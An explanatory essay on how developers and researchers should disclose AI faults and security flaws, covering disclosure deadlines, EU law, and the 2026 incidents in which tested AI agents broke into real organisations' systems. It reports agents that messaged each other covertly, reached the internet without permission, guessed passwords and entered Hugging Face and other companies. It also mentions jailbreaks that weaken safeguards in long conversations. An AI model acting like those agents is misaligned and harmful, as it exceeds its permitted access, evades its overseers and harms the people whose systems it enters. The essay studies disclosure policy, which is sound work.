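If the chance of a real fault is one in two, the early warning saves an average of 0.36 lives. A false alarm would have to reduce the later response by 0.36 / (0.5 × 2.43), or about 30%, to cancel that gain.

The possibility of a false-alarm effect is a good reason to be careful about warning people on a slight suspicion, but a much weaker reason to hold back when the fault is as likely as not. With a slight suspicion, the developer could ask a few hospitals to check their orders before warning them all. None of the tornado studies tested what happens when the sender promptly explains that the warning was wrong and why it was sent. A good correction may preserve some trust, but there is little basis for estimating how much.

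### Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments on AI warnings mostly test general advice to be careful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. Some participants saw a disclaimer or another prompt to think carefully. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also led people to reject some good advice and generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the model.

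A warning about a particular fault should work better than a general one because it tells people which answers to doubt, but this is a guess. There seems to be no published trial up to 2026 in which a developer told some users about a specific AI fault, waited to tell others, and compared what they did. A company could test this ethically by delaying some warnings about a minor fault, or by sending everyone the warning at once in two wordings. If a fault might kill someone, the company shouldn't delay anyone's warning for an experiment.

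### When the developer can switch the feature off

The recall figures are probably too pessimistic for AI software that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can repair it without users doing anything. NHTSA officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they were seeing more car recalls that manufacturers could fix with a remote software update.

Quarantine is the closest tested equivalent to disabling a function before a repair exists, and it raised the response from 76% to 87% even though customers could release themselves without fixing anything. Removing the dosing function would go further, because it would prevent new wrong doses from that function even if the pharmacist never read the message. It would also cause more disruption than an email. About 11% of the notified customers in the quarantine study complained about the disruption, and 16% were unwilling to change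 how they used their devices. Hospital staff who feel the same way may paste patients' details into a general chatbot instead, which could be worse. For a model that people download and run themselves, the security trials are the better guide.

Recipients in the security trials usually had a repair available, which should make acting easier than in the dosing case. But the danger was often to strangers or to a website, and a hospital has much stronger reasons to protect its own patients. The response to a credible call about double doses would probably be well above 18%, but no trial has measured it.

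Hospitals have to recheck earlier doses even after the function is disabled. Suppose 100 hospitals use the assistant and 76 of them recheck their patients after an email, the same share as among the internet provider's customers. Some patients at the other 24 may still be bleeding from those doses. The developer should ask every hospital to confirm that it has rechecked, and keep phoning those that haven't.

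## How to warn people without helping attackers

The developer of the dosing assistant could post its notice about doubled doses on a public website without helping anyone attack a hospital. The error happens without any attack, and an attacker gains little from knowing that the software confuses pounds with kilograms.

Suppose instead that a researcher finds a security flaw in the assistant that would let an outsider change the doses at any hospital, and no fix exists yet. Announcing the flaw would let hospitals protect their patients, but attackers would also learn that there is a flaw worth looking for.

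The earlier decision rule can include this danger. Let *a* be the deaths per day that a warning causes by helping attackers. For a confirmed flaw, the rule is to warn when

*r* · *c* > *w* + *a*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers who find the flaw on their own would kill one patient every ten days (*r* = 0.1). The developer asks pharmacists to check every dose, which prevents 30% of those deaths (*c* = 0.3) but causes 0.005 deaths a day through delays (*w*). If the notice leaves out how the attack works, the deaths it adds by helping attackers (*a*) might also be 0.005 a day, and the warning saves 0.03 − 0.005 − 0.005 = 0.02 lives a day. If the developer also publishes the technique, *a* might be 0.1, and the warning causes a net 0.075 deaths a day. Publishing the technique raises *a* without raising *c*, because it doesn't help pharmacists check doses.

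For an accidental fault, *a* is close to zero, so a developer has no good reason to delay a notice about a unit error by calling it a security matter. Some faults are both accidental and exploitable. For example, ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, which can harm a distressed user and can also help someone who wants dangerous instructions.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

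Security researchers usually deal with this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shows how the procedure works for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. These time limits apply to reports from January 2027:

1. **Private report.** Anthropic sends the developer a description of the flaw that a human researcher has confirmed, with a suggested repair if it has one.
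2. **Acknowledgement.** The developer replies. If it hasn't done so within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. **Deadline.** Anthropic plans to publish after 30 days if the flaw is serious and after 45 days otherwise. A developer that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.
4. **Fix.** The developer repairs the flaw and releases an update.
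5. **Publication.** Users learn that they need the update. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes the full technical details, so that they have time to install it.

The finder usually sets the deadline, though the developer can ask for more time. Before Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, the team's researchers let developers choose the date. Many fixes then took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). Project Zero gives developers 90 days, and up to July 2025 they fixed 95.5% of the flaws in time. Software companies may have become faster for other reasons as well, but the improvement is hard to explain without the deadline.

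The urgent first step is to warn the affected organization privately. In August 2026, a private call from OpenAI to Services Australia would have carried almost no risk of helping attackers, but a press release would have directed them to a Medicare portal that was still vulnerable.

### How long the secrecy should last

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model the choice of a deadline. One player is a planner that acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure. The other is the software's developer. In simplified form, the variables are:

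- *T*, the protected period: the number of days before the planner publishes the flaw
- *τ*, the day on which the developer releases a fix
- *C*(*τ*), the cost of producing the fix, which is higher if the fix comes sooner
- *L*(*τ*, *T*), users' losses from attacks, which grow faster if the flaw is public and unfixed
- *λ*, the share of those losses that the developer bears, for example because customers leave

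The developer chooses *τ* to minimise *C* + *λL*. The planner wants to minimise *C* + *L*, but can choose only *T*. Because the developer bears only part of the losses, it typically releases the fix later than would be best for everyone. The planner can get the fix released sooner by shortening the protected period, and sometimes the developer then releases it on the day the period ends.

In this example, again with invented numbers, attacks cost users $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public and unfixed. The developer bears a quarter of these losses, and a fix on day *τ* costs it $9 million divided by *τ*. Everyone installs the fix immediately.

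| Protected period | Fix released | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 19 | $0.47 million | $1.90 million | $2.37 million |
| 10 days | Day 19 | $0.47 million | $1.00 million | $1.47 million |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $0.30 million | $0.30 million | $0.60 million |
| 90 days | Day 60 | $0.15 million | $0.60 million | $0.75 million |

The best period here is 30 days. A 90-day period makes no difference because the developer would finish on day 60 anyway. With a 10-day period, the developer still finds it cheaper to take 19 days, which leaves users exposed to a publicly known flaw for nine days.

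Arora, Telang and Xu also consider workarounds, ways for users to protect themselves without a fix. If some users have one, the planner should publish sooner. But earlier publication can hurt the users who don't, and sometimes increases total harm. A hospital with a pharmacist on every shift could check each dose after an early notice. A small clinic with nobody to check doses at night would gain nothing from the notice and would face better-informed attackers, so the developer should call the clinic before publishing and offer to switch the function off.

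Later evidence supports the main prediction. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a developer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. If that rate stayed constant, an average wait of 50 days would fall to about 20. The data are from the early 2000s, when attacks and repairs took much more human work.

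### Announcing that a flaw exists

A finder can announce that a flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it. Willis (2025) introduced a trial of this at Project Zero. Within about a week of privately reporting a flaw, the team publishes who received the report, which product it concerns, the report date and the date the deadline expires. It withholds technical details, attack code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. For example, one entry on Project Zero's list in November 2026 gives only "Apple", "macOS Frameworks", 30 October 2026 and 28 January 2027.

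Willis wanted to help companies that build products on other companies' software. Such a company may not know that its supplier has received a report, or even that the supplier has a fix it should pass on. The maker of a dosing assistant is in the same position if the flaw is in somebody else's language model.

Critics raised good objections. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) warned that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic, and that Google isn't neutral because it competes with some of the companies it names. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to developers, includes severity in its list of *Upcoming Advisories*, which had 719 entries in August 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), an online discussion of the trial, a commenter pointed out that a stable open-source project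 may make fewer than ten security-relevant changes in 90 days. With so few changes, anyone who knows that a fix is coming can quickly find it in the public code and attack users before they update.

Project Zero's notices are also of little use to an ordinary user, since they include no advice. The developer of the dosing assistant could give hospitals something to do:

> **Security flaw in the dosing assistant: check every proposed dose.** An outsider may be able to change the doses that version 4.2 proposes. We have confirmed the flaw but do not know whether anyone has used it. Until we write again, have a pharmacist check each proposed dose against the patient's record before anyone gives it. Do not stop a patient's medicine because of this notice alone. We are working on a fix and will write again by 10:00 tomorrow. We are holding back the technical details and will publish them by 30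 April. If your security staff need help checking your systems, call our duty desk on [number]. We will call back on a number we already have for your hospital.

It helps to look for advice that protects people whatever method the attacker uses, because the notice then doesn't have to reveal the method. For example, a notice could tell a hospital to check patients' doses. Telling it to switch off a particular setting may be more convenient for the hospital, but it would show an attacker where to start.

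### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

EU law now requires a similar approach once an attack has begun. Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, hardware and software manufacturers must report security flaws that attackers are using, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. This duty began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*; NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of the Act's other rules start in December 2027.

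The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, what they can do to limit the damage. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may tell them itself. The 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to reports to the authorities, and the Act sets no specific deadline for informing users. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain the attack technique to users, and the national team can delay passing a sensitive report to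 its counterparts in other countries.

Freshfields explains that manufacturers must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. They don't have to report a flaw that only a friendly researcher knows about. This threshold is sensible because secrecy protects people much less once an attacker has learned the technique. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty covers products that manufacturers no longer support, but they don't have to search those products for flaws.

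The Act would not cover the dosing assistant if it counted as a medical device, because medical devices have their own rules. It also generally does not cover services that run entirely online. So for many AI systems, Article 14 is more useful as a model for other laws than as a source of protection.

### What is different about flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder knowing whom to tell. A method of getting around one AI company's safeguards (a "jailbreak") often works on other companies' models too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites such shared flaws as a reason AI needs better ways to report problems. If a researcher tells only one developer, that developer's fix may alert attackers while other models are still vulnerable to the jailbreak.

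Telling more companies about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If a researcher tells 20 companies and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. Longpre and colleagues propose shared infrastructure for distributing reports to the companies that may be affected. A coordinator could first ask each developer to run a test, then send the full details only to those whose models fail, with one publication date for all of them. The test would reveal something about the flaw, so the coordinator would have to run it for the developers or send it to only a few of them.

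A second difference is that a model may never be completely fixed. A developer can train it to refuse a harmful request, but a different wording may succeed the next day. If publication has to wait for a fix, it could wait forever, and a developer could call any small improvement a fix to satisfy the finder. For these flaws, it would be better to set a date for publishing a standing notice, like the one that would have suited ChatGPT's weakness in long conversations. Developers and trusted testers could keep the technique private for longer, but that is harder to justify once it is circulating online, because the people trying to defend against it may then be the only ones who don't have it.

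Outside researchers who find these flaws could also lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. They have to make a model misbehave to show that it can, and a company's terms of use may forbid that. Some will keep quiet, and others will post the flaw anonymously without telling the company, which is the worst outcome for users.

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to adopt broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. They also want a standard flaw report, so that a developer can reproduce the problem without a long exchange of messages. The breadth matters because a programme that covers only security flaws might turn away a researcher who had found the doubled doses by testing invented patients. But a company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company, so researchers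 would still need protection in law.

### Thousands of reports and few fixes

In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in ordinary software much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's public dashboard for flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
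| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck took these numbers from a separate ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings, and that ledger seems to miss many fixes. When Garrity (2026) wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September, the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws in the following two months. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures,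 also concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading.

At a rate of 208 fixes every two months, clearing the 4,458 reported flaws that still have no fix would take more than three years, and new reports keep coming.

Some of the reports don't warrant a fix. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that maintainers now receive high-quality reports from language models instead of mostly "slop". The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience with the service. They rejected 19 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck examined, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) links the gap between findings and fixes to the slow pace of human review. The new service moves that review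 to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

The danger from the backlog is hard to estimate. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found only two with evidence that attackers had used them. But published flaws usually have a fix, so they may be a poor guide to the danger from unfixed ones.

AI developers could copy one feature of the ledger to record incidents. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. A developer that published a hash of its first internal incident report could later prove what it had known on that date, though an outsider would still have to make sure that it published one.

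### Whether fixed embargoes still make sense

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45 because, as *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains, a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Similarly, the older *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy: A Hacker's Game* presents a model in which disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws, and AI has made that search much easier.

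Project Zero is shortening its deadline more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that the team will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, usually whether or not a fix exists. The deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can't keep negotiating over each one. Developers had warned that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still improving their procedures. Some companies might also give up on a deadline they couldn't meet, or fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones.

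Until 2026, Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw did little to help attackers, because turning its reports into working attacks took a lot of skill and effort. That argument is much less convincing now. Silvanovich herself writes that attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so she drops the team's 30-day delay between a fix and the publication of details. Anthropic is keeping a delay of the same length, which probably still hinders unskilled attackers, but users shouldn't count on having 30 safe days to install an update.

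The worked example shows why the right deadline is uncertain. Suppose AI lets attackers do four times as much damage while a flaw is secret, so users lose $40,000 a day instead of $10,000. The best length for the protected period then falls from 30 days to about 19. But if the developer also has a long queue of other reports, and a fix by any given date costs four times as much, the best length rises to about 38 days. Whether 30 days is too short depends on whether AI speeds up repairs as much as discovery, and the backlog suggests that so far it hasn't.

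Shorter deadlines don't limit the wait before a flaw is reported. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reports a flaw, but it has confirmed more flaws than it has had the capacity to report, and it agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large batches. Agreeing on a pace is considerate, but an attacker using a model may find the same flaw before Anthropic reports it. The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

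Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed can't replace a process based on people and trust. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI similarly lets maintainers decide who learns of them first. Maintainers know best who depends on their software, but they also have the most reason to want more time before disclosure, so their discretion needs a limit.

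A fixed date is still a sensible limit on how long users can go without knowing they are in danger. There is less reason to publish the attack technique automatically on that date, especially if a volunteer is still working through 45 reports or the flaw could kill someone. The finder could instead name the product, state how severe the flaw is and tell users how to protect themselves, then give the developer one short extension before releasing the rest.

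### Who should learn what, and when

A developer or researcher who has found a dangerous fault could ask these questions in order:

1. **Could someone cause the harm on purpose?** If not, secrecy protects nobody. Send the exposed users a full notice as soon as the ordinary decision rule favours one.
2. **Who can stop the danger today?** Tell them privately within hours, with all the technical details. This usually means the developer, or an operator such as Services Australia whose own system is open. If the same flaw may affect other companies' models, bring in a coordinator.
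3. **Is anyone already using the flaw, or is the technique already public?** If so, tell the authorities within 24 hours and the exposed users at once, even without a fix.
4. **Can users protect themselves without knowing the technique?** If they can, send them the product, the versions, the severity and the advice now. If they can't do anything, an early notice mainly helps attackers, and it can wait for a fix or the deadline.
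5. **Would the advice reveal the flaw?** If so, look for broader advice, such as checking every dose or switching off the whole product. Phone the most exposed operators before writing to everyone.
6. **When does the secrecy end?** Set a date in the first private report, and say what would bring it forward. An attack should, and so should a leak.
7. **Who is still exposed after the fix?** Keep the warning up until they have installed it. If no fix will ever be complete, replace the warning with a permanent notice that gives the latest failure rate.

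## Why companies disclose late and what makes them disclose sooner

Most of the AI agent incidents that became public in 2026 had happened weeks or months earlier. In several cases, a company started investigating or speaking publicly only because someone else had spoken first.

### How one disclosure led to the next

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It didn't know whose agent it was, and it had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared findings the same day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. These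 dates come from OpenAI's later technical report.

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives OpenAI's announcement as the reason for the search. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

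All three cases involved Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, which Anthropic notified on 27 July. Irregular had also tested other companies' models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports a statement from Irregular's spokesperson that the company notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the public heard about one problem at one supplier as if it were four separate breakouts. Google was the last to disclose, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked.

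Accounts differ on how long Google had known. 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's story, says Irregular notified Google in May, which would mean about four months of silence. Late July is more likely. Irregular itself and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) both give that date, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the faulty test setup before its July search.

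| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Affected party told | Authority told | Public told | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after it had found the attack itself | EU AI Office, date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement and an internal alert |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the affected party is a government agency) | 24 September, by the prime minister | A search of old records after the Hugging Face attack |
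| OpenAI: tests run by Irregular | May | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | By August | Unknown |
| OpenAI: 19 published cases, which may overlap with the others | Mostly May and June | Unknown | Unknown for most | Unknown for most | By 16 October | Apparently a new policy of publishing such cases |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, except one it couldn't reach at first | Unknown | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement |
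| Anthropic: fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September | Unknown; the first search had missed it |
| Anthropic: test by the UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is a government body | 4 August, by the institute | The institute's own report |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Before or around 18 September, date unknown | Unknown | 18 September | A newspaper's questions |
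| Meta: one outside service | May | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |

The figure of 19 cases comes from Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the date of the UK institute's report.

Most of the gaps are in the columns for affected parties and authorities. An outsider can find out when a company told the press, but often not when it told the people whose systems its model had entered, which matters more. None of the companies has said that a legal deadline prompted its public announcement.

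### Nobody looked, or nobody recognised it

Late detection accounts for most of the delay in the cases with usable dates. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find its earliest incident and then six days to publish it. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for 54 days, and the public learned of it 43 days later. Google's delay before Irregular's notice was probably about as long as its delay afterward.

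Some people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline and repaired it, then resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

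OpenAI's technical report says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reasonably treats this timeline as the most interesting part of the report. OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, within a day of connecting it to its agents. But, as in the Medicare case, a reporting deadline would not have shortened the delay before that, here the eight weeks in which staff saw odd behaviour and didn't classify it as an incident.

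OpenAI is now writing down which model behaviour staff must escalate, and who may stop a test or notify an affected party. It also plans to have software end a test if the person it alerts doesn't respond quickly. Those rules might have changed the decision on 27 June. Whether they work depends on how low the company sets the thresholds, which it hasn't published.

### The reasons companies give

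OpenAI said it delayed disclosing the Medicare incident because it wanted a complete account first. The Hugging Face incident that same summer shows why that is a poor reason to wait. Hugging Face's first notice reported access to some internal data and credentials and said the company was still checking the effect on customers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company published a reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it on 30 July. The corrections did the company no obvious harm.

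In July, Anthropic believed that it had found every incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search had missed the fourth incident and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. If Anthropic had waited for a complete list before announcing the incidents, three organisations might not have learned until September that someone had been in their systems.

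Google gave a different reason for not announcing its incident. It called the incident "mistaken identity", not misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions). It said that Gemini had mistaken real sites for part of the exercise, guessed or found passwords for them, and stopped once it identified them as real. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

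This argument has some merit. Google told the affected companies and, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), said the model did no damage. The general public had nothing to switch off or check. But misalignment concerns why a model acted, and a website's owner wants to know about a break-in whatever the reason. Other customers of testing companies could also have used the information to check their own setups. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern. That is the better rule, though OpenAI adopted it only after a bad summer.

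### The reasons they don't give

No company has said that it kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or losing secrets. These motives are plausible, but the evidence for them in the 2026 cases is circumstantial.

OpenAI used outside lawyers and had the security firm CrowdStrike assist them. This arrangement is common in the United States, partly because it can help keep experts' findings out of court. Criminal liability probably isn't the main worry yet. Fischer and Presta note that the American hacking statute requires intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. Silence also has legal risks. According to Merken and Scarcella, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresented its product's safety by concealing known weaknesses.

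Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a long technical report than for withholding a first notice. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype, and a full description would reveal information about it to competitors. A first notice can be as short as "One of our agents entered your server in June", which reveals no trade secrets. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, executives at other companies were demanding details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. OpenAI had published one by 26 August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared. Five weeks seems reasonable for a 38-page report.

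The lack of a clear duty to report strengthens all the other reasons for delay. If the law doesn't say that an event must be reported, an employee who wants to report it has to persuade colleagues who can point to ways that reporting would hurt the company, and nobody has to justify waiting another week.

### Whether going first protects a reputation

Crisis communication researchers say an organisation is "stealing thunder" when it reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. In most experiments on this, participants read about a failure at a company, and the only difference between versions is whether the company or an outsider revealed it.

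*Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that students rated an organisation as more credible and its crisis as less severe if it had disclosed the crisis itself. In three experiments, *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2014) found that consumers trusted a company more and evaluated it more favourably after self-disclosure than after disclosure by a third party. An earlier study, *Stormy weather* (Arpan and Pompper, 2003), also found a drawback for companies, because journalists gave more credit to an organisation that came forward but were more interested in the story.

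These studies compare confessing with being exposed. A company deciding whether to disclose might also never be caught, and experiments of this design cannot show that confessing is better than that. The participants usually had no stake in the company and gave their opinions within minutes.

Evidence from markets involves real stakes, but the groups being compared differ. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that a company had withheld, and by about 0.7% when the company had disclosed it. Part of that gap is probably because companies hide their worst attacks, as the researchers also conclude.

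Hospitals provide some evidence on whether disclosure leads to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, where a cautious lawyer would have predicted a large increase. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop.

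### The choice as a calculation

Suppose a company looks only at money. Disclosing an incident costs it *D* in lost business and legal trouble. If it says nothing, there is a probability *q* that the incident comes out anyway. It then pays *D*, plus a fine *F* for failing to report, plus *X*, the extra damage from having hidden it. Disclosure is cheaper if

*D* < *q* · (*D* + *F* + *X*), which is the same as *F* + *X* > *D* · (1 − *q*) / *q*.

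With an invented *D* of $50 million, the fine and the extra damage together have to exceed these amounts:

| Chance that the incident comes out anyway | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 90% | $5.6 million |
| 98% | $1 million |

California's maximum fine of $1 million would therefore change a company's decision on its own only if the company were nearly certain to be found out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. The smallest developer that California can fine has annual revenue of $500 million, and the maximum fine is less than a day's revenue even for that company.

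Raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 90% reduces the necessary penalty by a factor of 36, which is a reason to support monitoring, whistleblowers, journalists and outside investigators. The other approach is to reduce *D*, so that a company or an employee has less to lose by reporting. If *D* falls to $10 million, the penalty needed at a 20% chance of exposure falls from $200 million to $40 million.

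### Fines and criminal liability

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would have been $10.5 billion for Alphabet, based on its 2024 revenue. In this calculation, that is enough to favor disclosure even if the chance of exposure is one in a hundred. But the fine, *F*, counts only if the law clearly required the report, and for most of the incidents in the table it is unclear whether any law did.

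Car recalls show how hard it is to isolate the effect of a fine. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the legal maximum and about two hours of its revenue, for reporting a deadly ignition-switch defect years late. American recalls reached a record of roughly 64 million vehicles the same year. But General Motors also faced congressional hearings, a criminal investigation and months of bad publicity, and any of these seems more likely than the fine to have frightened manufacturers into reporting.

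Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough and that the people in charge should be criminally liable (quoted from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Companies can treat a fine as a business expense more easily than a prison sentence. Security executives at other companies paid close attention when Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted in 2022 over his part in hiding a data breach from federal regulators. He received three years' probation.

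The effect of a criminal law on disclosure depends heavily on what it punishes. Sullivan's case was about hiding an incident, and a law against that makes silence riskier without adding to the risk of disclosure. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering concerns the harm itself. It might prevent some incidents, but a manager who reports one could be giving prosecutors their first evidence. If Australia creates the offence, it should at least count a prompt report strongly in the company's favour.

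### What pilots get in exchange for a report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly crashed in the same way on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grew out of that accident.

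A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong. The process then goes like this:

1. At least two analysts read the report, looking first for hazards that need immediate attention.
2. If they find one, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or another organisation that can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
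4. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and a date stamp, and keeps no copy.
5. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence in an enforcement case. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still record the violation but waive the fine or licence suspension, as long as the reporter:

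- filed within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it
- broke the rule by accident
- has had no FAA violation in the previous five years
- did not show a lack of competence or qualification

The bargain excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. This keeps the bargain defensible, because nobody can use it to escape responsibility for a death.

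The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Some pilots file mainly to protect their licences, but that matters little because the protection is meant to encourage reporting. It is hard to show that protection alone produces so many reports, since the railway scheme that copied the system also offered confidentiality and few companies joined.

If the same rules had applied to AI developers in 2026, a member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour on 26 May would have had until 5 June to file a report. The employee who advised against stopping the test on 27 June would have had until 7 July, four days before the attack. An analyst who read both reports might have seen a pattern that OpenAI's leaders had missed and phoned them. But perhaps neither person would have filed, because neither thought anything serious had happened. Immunity would have done little to change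 that, since it makes people less afraid to report an incident but doesn't help them recognise one.

NASA's scheme protects individuals, but the FAA has a separate programme for airlines. The FAA generally forgoes a fine if an airline reports its own violation before the agency finds out, stops it at once and fixes the cause. This programme is closer to what an AI developer would want. It also gives the airline a reason to report quickly, since the airline must report before the agency discovers the violation.

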